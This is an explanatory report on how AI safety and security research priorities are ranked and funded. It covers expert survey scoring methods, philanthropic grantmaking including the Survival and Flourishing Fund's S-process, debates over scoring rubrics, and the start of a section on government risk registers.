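The scores still can't serve as amounts of good per dollar. The highest, 21.25, is about 4.5 times the lowest, 4.67, which belongs to research on how training algorithms move towards a solution, but that doesn't mean the first area would do 4.5 times as much good. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that progress would be significant, and someone can agree strongly while expecting a modest benefit. A funder who split a budget in proportion to the promise scores would be treating strength of agreement as a measure of benefit.

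### Important, but not for $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues also list areas with high importance and much lower tractability. Their summary counts eight:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
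| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. Eliciting latent knowledge means extracting information that a model has learned but does not report. The results section lists a ninth area, a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, which has the smallest gap between the two ratings.

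The summary describes these eight areas as "not tractable" at this level of funding, which is stronger than the ratings support. Only two averaged below 3, the neutral rating. Respondents leaned towards thinking that $10 million would bring significant progress in four of the eight, including confidential computing.

Understanding how language models reason is on both lists, as one of the 15 most promising areas and as one of the important areas that $10 million can't do much for. O'Brien and colleagues write that an area had to average at least 4 on both criteria to count as most promising, but this one averaged 3.50 for tractability. Another of the 15, on safety when several AI systems interact, averaged 3.86. The published list is the 15 areas with the highest scores. Applying the stated rule would replace these two with research on communication between AI agents and on aligning AI with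 several value systems at once, which ranked 16th and 19th.

The security areas ranked low because the survey asked about a $10 million budget. Access control tied for the third-highest importance rating but ranked 44th, because respondents doubted that $10 million would make much difference. Someone with $200 million to spend would need new tractability ratings, since the existing ones don't show which of these areas would benefit most from that much money.

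### Converting the marks before averaging

Gekker and colleagues combined three numbers for each of their 68 security projects:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Effort covers a project's cost and the complexity of organising, coordinating and carrying it out. The added 1 represents the new project itself and prevents the division by zero that can occur in the three-factor formula.

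Before averaging importance, Gekker and colleagues converted the 1–5 ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the guide they had given the experts. A 5 now counts as much as ten 4s or a hundred 3s, and a 1 counts against the project. On Saeri and colleagues' severity scale, each step added only one point, so a catastrophe counted for little more than severe harm. Gekker's conversion avoids that problem, but it makes the average depend mostly on how many experts gave a 5.

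Suppose ten experts all give one project a 4, while another project receives three 5s and seven 3s. On the original scale the first project ranks higher, with an average of 4.0 against 3.6. After conversion the second ranks higher, with an average of 30.7 against 10, because its three 5s contribute 300 of its 307 points.

A reversal like this occurred at the top of the published importance ranking. The national deterrence strategy came first with 46.89, and confidential computing came fourth with 42.73. The published averages fit nine ratings for deterrence (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2) and eleven for confidential computing (four 5s and seven 4s). On the original scale, those ratings average 4.00 for deterrence and 4.36 for confidential computing. Confidential computing ranks lower because 5s make up a smaller share of its ratings.

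The result also depends on how much more each rating is worth than the one below it. If each were worth three times as much, with marks of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, confidential computing would score 46.6 and deterrence 44.3.

Steep conversion also gives individual raters a lot of influence. If one of the four experts who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, its score would have dropped by ten points to 36.89, and it would have ranked seventh. A one-point change moves the top item in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking to third.

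Whether the conversion is justified depends on why the experts disagree. If they use the scale in the same way but have different evidence, each might be right. Averaging the converted ratings then gives a sensible expected value, because an even chance of an enormous benefit is worth more than a certain moderate one. But some people give top ratings more freely than others. If that is why the experts disagree, the conversion turns this habit into a large difference in apparent importance, and such habits are unlikely to average out in a small group. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their expert groups were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

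The conversion also makes disagreement harder to measure. In an example from the paper, seven experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.48 on the original scale but 43.5 after conversion, which is larger than the project's average converted score of 37. Gekker and colleagues therefore base their measure of disagreement on the original ratings and show it as a shade of red.

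The standard deviation of a project's ratings shows how much the experts disagreed about it, which helps readers judge how far to rely on its rank. It averaged 0.89 across the 68 projects. The experts disagreed more than average about deterrence, which ranked first (1.12), and much less than average about confidential computing, which ranked fourth (0.52).

### What decides cost-effectiveness

Gekker and colleagues publish importance and cost-effectiveness scores for 20 projects but not the effort scores or the number of existing efforts. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers the product of the two, which is the denominator of the formula:

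| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Security audits | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 60 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 0.17 | About 230 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | About 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | 1,300 to 1,800 |
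| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 1,700 to 2,800 |

The last two are ranges because the published scores are rounded to two decimal places. A cost-effectiveness of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025.

Among the 20 projects, importance varies about fivefold, from 8.75 to 46.89, but the denominator varies at least 400-fold, so it largely determines the order. The ten most cost-effective projects all have denominators of about 60 or less, while the nine that appear only on the importance list are all above 200.

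None of those nine could have reached the cost-effectiveness top ten, even with the highest possible importance rating. If every expert had given the deterrence strategy a 5, its importance would have been 100 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.38, below the 0.51 needed for tenth place. Public-private partnerships would have reached about 0.44, and confidential computing no more than 0.06.

The 20 projects are not typical of all 68, since each was included for ranking near the top on one of the two measures. Some of the other 48 may have importance scores close to zero or even negative, which would keep even a very easy project out of the top ten. Importance scores may therefore matter more for screening out weak projects than for ordering strong ones.

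A funder would benefit from knowing whether a large denominator reflects difficulty or crowding. Crowding is a reason to look elsewhere, while a difficult area may only need a bigger budget. Gekker and colleagues say that existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, which suggests difficulty rather than crowding. They gave the effort raters a rubric but did not print it, so readers can't check this directly.

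The published numbers allow an indirect check. If effort ran from 1 to 5, confidential computing would need at least 341 existing efforts to reach a denominator of 1,700. That is implausible, because the researchers counted only projects aimed specifically at the same goal and large enough to make substantial progress. It would also make existing efforts by far the most influential factor. The remark makes sense if the effort scores, like the importance scores, were on a steeply rising scale. The cost-effectiveness ranking would then depend more on seven people's estimates of difficulty than on the workshop's judgement of importance.

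### Existing efforts and the first place

Gekker and colleagues had no information on how much each effort contributes, so in the term for existing efforts they divided a project's value equally among the existing efforts and the new one. If ten efforts are under way, an eleventh gets one eleventh of the credit.

Dividing the credit equally among efforts does not measure how much one more effort would help. Suppose each effort has an independent 10 percent chance of solving the problem and one success is enough. The first effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and the eleventh adds about 3.5. The eleventh is therefore worth 35 percent as much as the first, but the formula values it at only 9 percent. In this case, the formula undervalues work in crowded areas. It would overvalue that work if the existing efforts were almost certain to succeed without help.

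Undercounting existing efforts inflates a project's score most when the researchers found few or none, and these are also the projects that the formula favours. If they missed one effort, the true score is half the published one when they had counted none, but only about 8 percent lower when they had counted ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed private and confidential work, particularly in industry and government.

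Such details can affect even the top-ranked proposal, a resource hub that would offer an open library of guidance and training material. If the lowest possible effort score is 1, the hub's denominator of 3.8 can include at most two existing efforts. Counting just one missed effort would then move the hub to second or third place.

Its importance score is even less secure. The published figures fit twelve ratings (one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1) that average 2.75, below the middle of the scale. After conversion, the single 5 supplies 100 of the 105 points. If that expert had given a 4, importance would have dropped from 8.75 to 1.25 and cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, putting the item well outside the top ten.

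Even without the conversion, the hub's low denominator would keep it first among the 20 published projects, because no other project has a denominator below 11.5 and no average can exceed 5. A funder can reasonably support it as a cheap and easy project. But most of the experts who rated it did not consider it important, and calling it the "most cost-effective priority in AI security" would give readers the opposite impression.

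The ranking of security audits is much more robust. They rank second on cost-effectiveness, with an importance score of 36.83, and four of their twelve ratings were 5s. Without one of those 5s, their cost-effectiveness score would fall from 1.74 to about 1.39, but they would still rank second.

### Why there are two lists

Only audits are in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 68 projects would share 1.5 projects on average, so the two top tens overlap about as little as they would by chance. Importance is part of the cost-effectiveness formula, which should increase the overlap. The projects that experts considered important must have been hard or crowded enough to cancel the advantage their importance gave them.

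The lists support this explanation. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes the cost-effective projects, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices, as foundational. The important projects tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents similarly rated several kinds of security engineering as very important but hard to advance with $10 million.

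The two formulas produce very different results from similar judgements. Both panels thought work on confidential computing was important and difficult. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, it had a tractability rating of 3.43 and ranked 23rd of 76, with about three-quarters of the top score. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, its cost-effectiveness is less than a hundredth of the resource hub's, mainly because their formula penalises difficulty more heavily.

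The case for publishing both lists is that organisations with different budgets need different advice. If the denominators are treated as rough prices, the ten most cost-effective projects would cost about 305 in total and provide 231 points of importance, while the deterrence strategy alone would cost about 260 and provide 47. These prices are only rough because the denominators include crowding as well as effort. A small organisation that can pay for only a few projects should start with the cheap ones.

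This argument weakens as budgets grow, because the cheap projects run out. The next published project after the top ten is background checks for staff, at a price of about 50, and then prices jump above 200. A government that has already funded the cheap projects needs the importance list to decide what to do next. If the expensive projects take many years, it also has reason to start them before finishing the cheap ones.

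Adding importance ratings together may also be misleading. A library of guidance, a shared vocabulary and a set of incident playbooks might together outscore hardware that seals model weights, but they can't replace it if a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the weights. When an attacker needs only one weak point, a funder has to ask which protections are missing, and neither list is designed to show that.

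The lists also rate whole areas, and an area that needs a lot of resources can include work that needs few. Only senior officials can adopt a national deterrence strategy, but Gekker and colleagues suggest that independent researchers could draft principles for responding to different attacks, or work out which legal powers the government already has. A small team at a think tank could do either. The strategy's cost-effectiveness score of 0.18 is therefore a poor guide to the value of that work, which would need its own estimates of effort and of how many others are doing it.

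## How philanthropic funders choose what to support

Grantmakers, the foundation staff who investigate proposals and recommend grants, use importance, tractability and neglectedness mainly to choose which areas to work in. None of the rankings above shows whether a particular team deserves $500,000, so grantmakers compare applicants case by case and rely much more on their own judgement.

### How much money there is

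Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, mainly gives away Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is nearly as large as its total for 2024.

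Coefficient Giving's leadership had not counted on such growth. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on starting organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028.

A bulletin on AI safety funders from the summer of 2026 covers the rest of the field. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, several funders can share the same evaluators. Many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses:

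| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |
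| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, while the bulletin's is $400 million. The bulletin's compiler added up published grants from two of the foundation's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, and had no data on unpublished grants. The $157 million in the CEO's letter covers only the technical AI safety team's giving. The letter also reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total includes money for malaria, farm animals and housing, so it isn't comparable with the $1 billion expected for AI in 2026.

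A commitment can also take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million in 2025 but may never pay some of it, because $9.7 million consists of matching pledges, which depend on donations from others (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The $30 million expected for SFF's 2026 programme isn't all for AI, because the programme also has rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

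The 2026 column adds up to almost $1.8 billion, but some of that is counted twice because Tallinn and Moskovitz also give through Lightcone Commons. Longview's $350 million is even less certain, because the compiler estimated it by doubling Longview's growth over half a year.

The bulletin's scope also excludes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Cummings (2026) reports that the coalition is pooling $500 million over five years. At an average of $100 million a year, it would rank level with Macroscopic Ventures.

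### From an area to a grant

Coefficient Giving first chooses which areas to fund. It has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money to the funds where an extra dollar would do more good until it would do about as much good in any of them. The three-factor formula fits this stage best, because staff can compare the budgets and problems of whole areas.

A change in tractability explains part of the recent growth in funding. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team concluded that more capable models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that progress now depended on money and talent rather than on finding useful lines of research. The team published a detailed call for proposals, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

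People close to the research made this judgement, and such judgements differ even within one foundation. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. The foundation has also sought wider opinion, for instance by commissioning the 2022 survey on intermediate goals.

Funders then issue a call for proposals. The AI governance call that closed in January 2026 had six subject areas, including law and international governance, and most were kinds of work rather than kinds of risk. A team worried about stolen model weights could have proposed a technical tool, a draft law or a company policy.

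Applicants began with an expression of interest that Coefficient Giving expected to take less than an hour. The funder typically replied within three weeks but gave little feedback because so many people applied.

Grantmakers then investigated the promising ones. The published criteria for AI governance grants list six considerations:

- whether the applicant's theory of change justifies the planned activities
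- the applicant's record on similar projects
- strategic judgement, meaning the ability to make sound decisions under uncertainty
- awareness of what could go wrong
- whether the budget is cost-effective for the project's goals
- whether the sum suits the fund

The foundation gives the criteria no weights and says it considers them "holistically". It has largely screened for importance by this point, because the call excluded projects without likely relevance to global catastrophic risks. It then judges tractability by looking at one team and its plan, and neglectedness by asking what would happen without the grant, which funders call counterfactual impact.

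A grantmaker considering the written audit standard in the earlier example would want to know whether companies would adopt it, whether the team had already written a standard that anyone used, and whether a standards body would write one without the grant. The experts who ranked security audits second for cost-effectiveness did not assess any of this. They also could not change a proposal, whereas a grantmaker can ask the team to request more money, drop a weak part of the plan, or make the second year's funding conditional on the first year's results.

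A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, and approval can be quick. The foundation first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before it approved $10 million for an institute he leads, which aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

### Looking for founders

In passive grantmaking, a funder's staff assess the proposals that arrive. In active grantmaking, they study an area, decide which organisation is missing, outline it, approach possible founders and help the chosen one start it. Coefficient Giving moved staff to active grantmaking when it closed the governance call.

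In spring 2026 its staff thought dozens of such projects were needed, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology to verify that parties are keeping to an agreement, and more specialised third-party auditors. Auditing had also done well in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. Even if the two groups reached this view independently, a foundation can't fund an auditing firm until it finds someone able to run it.

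Active grantmaking changes how the three criteria apply. A passive grantmaker can only compare the projects people propose, so an important problem with no applicants gets no funding. An active grantmaker looks for these problems. But tractability then depends on recruiting a founder, which is hard to predict, and the search takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant.

Coefficient Giving argues in a letter that helping to create grant opportunities can be worthwhile. Many of its best grants were far above its usual bar for funding but became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated the organisation. It also warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. A funder who supports anything above the bar is more open to what applicants know. The trap is riskiest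 where one foundation provides most of the money, because its mistaken view of what is missing could shape the whole field.

### Too few grantmakers

Several people in the field argue that AI safety is now short of grantmakers rather than money. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. The bulletin's figure of 70 staff at Coefficient Giving alone is higher, probably because it includes managers and others who don't investigate grants.

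The former grantmaker had seen plausible proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to examine them. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its impact. When it advertised for grantmakers in spring 2026, it said a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if a post stayed empty, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

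A sceptic who had evaluated grants for SFF replied that five well-known organisations, including the evaluation group METR, could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions to such groups after a month or two of part-time work. The sceptic argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if these evaluators do it well, and that SFF should stop if they don't.

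Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation might still lack money because it wants other donors, its extra work falls below the foundation's bar for funding, it has found new uses for money since its last grant, or it is waiting for someone to investigate a renewal. Only the last two reasons point to a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more of them would not get work below the bar funded unless they found reasons to rate it higher.

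The shortage therefore depends partly on how carefully a funder wants to choose. Coefficient Giving could spend the money sooner by investigating less, and it has already shortened its investigations and removed approval steps. But investigating less makes it more likely to fund something useless or harmful.

When staff time is scarce, ranking projects by good done per dollar can give the wrong order. Suppose a funder's bar is one unit of benefit per dollar. A $200,000 grant would produce three units per dollar, which is 400,000 units more than the same money would produce at the bar. A $10 million grant would produce 1.2 units per dollar, which is 2 million units above the bar. If each takes 40 hours to investigate and the grantmaker has time for only one, the larger grant is the better choice, although it does much less good per dollar.

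This reasoning favours large organisations, and also existing grantees, whom staff already know. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's 226 published grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund, a platform that lets individuals make grants independently, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. A newcomer who needs $30,000 may do better with a small funder, even if the large one would rate the project highly.

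### How the S-process works

SFF relies on temporary evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, and combines their judgements with an algorithm. It calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because participants can simulate how the money would flow under different choices. In 2025, twelve recommenders took part. The process has five steps:

1. Organisations apply, and the recommenders divide up the applications they will examine closely.
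2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve giving the value of each further dollar. In the basic version, the recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be worthless, and how the curve bends in between.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, giving the value of letting each one direct another dollar.
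5. The algorithm gives the next small sum, such as $1,000, to the recommender the funder values most at that point. It assigns the money to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, updates all the curves and repeats until the budget runs out.

The funder can then adjust the results before making the grants.

Suppose a funder has $500,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. Three groups have applied: one would write an audit standard, one would test models for dangerous abilities, and one would run a citizens' assembly on AI. To keep the example short, the money moves in blocks of $100,000. These are the values that each person gives to successive blocks:

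| Whose value, and for what | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: audit standard | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: model testing | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: citizens' assembly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: audit standard | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: model testing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: citizens' assembly | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Funder: money directed by Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Funder: money directed by Ben | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

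The funder values Ana's first block most, at 10, so Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the audit standard. Ben's first block comes next, at 9. Ben also valued the first $100,000 for the audit standard most, but Ana has already provided it. Ben values the next $100,000 there at only 5 and the citizens' assembly at 8, so Ben chooses the assembly.

Ana directs the next two blocks, which the funder values at 8 and 6. She gives one to the audit standard, which she values at 7, and the other to model testing, which she values at 6. Ben gives the last block to the assembly. The audit standard and the assembly end up with $200,000 each, and model testing with $100,000.

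The assembly receives 40 percent of the money even though Ana considers it worthless. This is deliberate, because the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Averaging Ana's and Ben's values instead would have moved $100,000 from the assembly to model testing.

Unlike a simple average, the S-process is also not affected by how generously each person marks. If Ben doubled every mark, the S-process would produce the same grants, because it compares Ben's marks only with one another. A simple average would shift $100,000 from model testing to the assembly. Gekker and colleagues' conversion of ratings showed that such marking habits can decide a ranking.

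The funder's trust in each recommender matters as much as the recommenders' views of the applicants. If the funder valued Ben's second block at 3 instead of 5, Ana would direct the last $100,000 and give it to model testing, even though nobody's opinion of any project had changed.

But an evaluator can gain by being dishonest. Suppose Ana guesses that Ben will pay for the audit standard, and understates its value as 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ana's first block then goes to model testing, and Ben pays for the first $100,000 of the audit standard. By the end, the audit standard and model testing have $200,000 each and the assembly has $100,000. The result is worth 27 by Ana's true values, instead of 23. SFF depends on recommenders choosing not to do this.

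Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process in which evaluators or funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, as its founder Oliver Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons*. If Ana directs $300,000 and Ben directs $200,000, Ana would pay $60,000 and Ben $40,000 of any $100,000 that both wanted to give. This is fairer to whoever would otherwise have paid first. But Ana could still save money by pretending not to want the project, since only those who ask to fund it share the cost.

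### What the curves funded

The 2025 round shows how much the choice of recommender can matter. SFF had a main track with six recommenders, and a fairness track and a freedom track with three each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, received recommendations of about $1.56 million from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. The AI & Democracy Foundation received $195,000, all from the fairness track.

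Tallinn's trust in the recommenders also changed the balance between the tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million each for the fairness and freedom tracks, but the freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. However, recommenders often supported applications from other tracks, and groups that had flagged their work as relevant to fairness received $14.3 million in total, or 42 percent of the money.

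To give the group as a whole some influence, SFF averaged everyone's curves into a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", scaling them so that each person had equal influence. Its recommendations accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and were the largest source of support for FAR AI, a research organisation.

Because the curves extend beyond the budget, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could also calculate what more money would have funded. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that an extra $5 million would have brought another $780,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio and $220,000 to METR. With an extra $15 million, SecureBio would have received another $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. A donor with a little money to add would therefore start with SecureBio, while one with much more would give more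 to METR than to SecureBio. Few expert rankings can be used this way, because they give each item one score whatever the budget.

The recommenders' curves account for neglectedness only within the SFF round. Each grant lowers the value of the next dollar to the same applicant, but the algorithm has no information about what Coefficient Giving will fund later. If Coefficient Giving would have filled the gap anyway, SFF's grant mainly saves Coefficient Giving money. A recommender has to anticipate this and lower the applicant's curve.

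### A recommender's complaints

*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender after the 2026 round, argues that they often fail to do so. It supports the basic idea of the S-process but criticises nearly everything about how SFF runs it. Many recommenders had no grantmaking experience and little access to what professional grantmakers knew about the applicants.

Some recommenders also drew curves that did not match their views. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After the author objected, the recommender changed some of them. A commenter who may have been that person agreed with the post overall but said the figure had made more sense in context. The basic controls can also cause a mismatch. For example, if a recommender thinks a group has excellent uses for $200,000 and none beyond that, a steadily falling curve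 will undervalue the last dollars of that amount.

Time was another problem. SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score them all for interest in an hour, which leaves 18 to 24 seconds per application. The author thinks they read no application in full, and says recommenders often used AI summaries. Applicants waited five months from the deadline to a decision.

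SFF staff corrected some of this in the comments. Recommenders had to skim all 200 or so proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they did divide the work. For urgent needs, a separate group of 30 to 40 people can approve "speculation grants" before the main round. These grants came to more than $8 million in April and May 2026. They also act as a filter, because an applicant needs one to be sure of consideration in the main round.

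Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four rounds, agrees with the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He writes that there were more than 200 applications, too many for anyone to keep track of, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". His overall view of SFF is still positive. The critic is also positive in one respect, estimating that SFF achieves over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. This estimate is one participant's guess, made before the funders had decided on the 2026 grants.

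Better software and fewer required tasks could fix many of these faults. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise. It also pays them 2 percent of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. The fee lets evaluators afford longer investigations, but it also rewards them for telling funders what they want to hear.

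Other limits are harder to remove. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a 2026 post that compares the S-process with an ordinary foundation, notes that foundation staff can follow a grantee for years, move quickly and attach conditions to a grant. One commenter added that a recommender hired for three months can't promise a founder money for a project that doesn't exist yet. The S-process is therefore poorly suited to active grantmaking, though funders can give individuals a budget to do it. SFF has more continuity than its critics suggest, since three to six recommenders typically return each year.

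Habryka's main argument for the S-process is that evaluators with different outlooks criticise one another in front of the funder. Foundation staff, by contrast, share a reputation, so they have reason to present a united front. A wealthy donor with little time could learn a lot from watching two informed people disagree about an applicant.

### Should funders use a scoring rubric?

A foundation could also limit the influence of individual judgement by scoring applications against written criteria. In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had run out of money, argued on the EA Forum that major AI safety funders should do this. The post said that five funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications: Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small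 grants. All five had turned the group down, so its head has reason to resent them but also knows first-hand how they explain their decisions.

In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and said its counterfactual impact did not meet an especially high bar for lobbying groups. Open Philanthropy gave no scores and did not explain how high the bar was. The critic asked how many bills, press mentions or meetings with officials the funder would have expected for $2 million, and said the group might have changed its plans or turned the work down if it had known this in 2023.

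The critic had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where judges used a published rubric. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. An independent panel scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and the final scores were public. For AI safety, the critic proposed a similar rubric that grantmakers could overrule if they explained why. Developing one might cost $600,000 a year, about half a percent of what Open Philanthropy then gave to AI governance.

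The claim that there were no formal criteria is slightly overstated. Open Philanthropy had published its six considerations, and the Long-Term Future Fund had its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, most recently 2.9. But Open Philanthropy's considerations had no weights, and the Fund's scores had no stated components. The letters give strong support to the more precise complaint that applicants could not tell how to earn a grant or why they had been turned down.

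The critic sent a draft to all five funders, and several offered factual corrections. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no functional fund had formalised criteria, but the homelessness programmes are counterexamples. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. A common rubric would require them to first agree on how to weight the criteria, and an unusual project might then lose the one supporter it needed.

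Another grantmaker feared that applicants would pursue points instead of the goal, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff if meetings earned points. The critic answered that a rubric could also score the quality of meetings. That would help, but someone would have to judge quality, which would bring back much of the subjectivity.

A third grantmaker once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the chance by 0.01 percentage points would score 100 micro-dooms. The grantmaker later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. The critic thought even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten would be better than none.

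Early grants give some support to choosing by judgement rather than by a scoring rubric. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several cohorts of around 100 people a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The original project would probably have scored too low for funding under a rubric that rewarded past results. But foundations tend to publicise grants that worked, and a fair test would also need to include early grants that failed and applicants that succeeded after a rejection.

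A rubric for homeless shelters works because many similar programmes produce results that people can count within a year. AI governance has few such results, as the critic acknowledges, so nobody can check whether a published bill should earn eight points and a press mention three. The lack of feedback is just as bad for intuition, because grantmakers can't learn much from experience if they rarely find out which grants helped.

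Funders could test whether their decisions are consistent by having two grantmakers assess the same 50 applications without consulting each other. If they chose very different ones, an applicant's chances would depend heavily on who read the proposal, which would be a strong reason to adopt a shared rubric. If they largely agreed, a rubric would improve decisions less, though publishing it would still help applicants. Funders could also record forecasts for both the projects they support and those they reject. Longview says it already includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant.

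Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators rank projects by priority without using a rubric. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see the rankings. Evaluators are encouraged but not required to explain them. Seeing the rankings lets funders compare evaluators' judgement, but applicants can find out why a project ranked low only if someone chooses to tell them.

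## How governments turn priorities into rules and programmes

Governments, like foundations, can fund work on their priorities, but governments can also ban a product, order its maker to test it, or require every water company to plan for an attack. To use those powers, officials need legal authority and a way of sorting risks that they can defend in public.

Governments sort AI risks in risk registers, in laws with tiers of duties, in guidance for risk managers and in agreements with companies. These methods differ most in the consequences of a high rank. Under EU law, a high rank can lead to a product's removal from the market, while in the British register it mostly leads to planning.

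### Risk registers

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, from flooding to attacks on satellites. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

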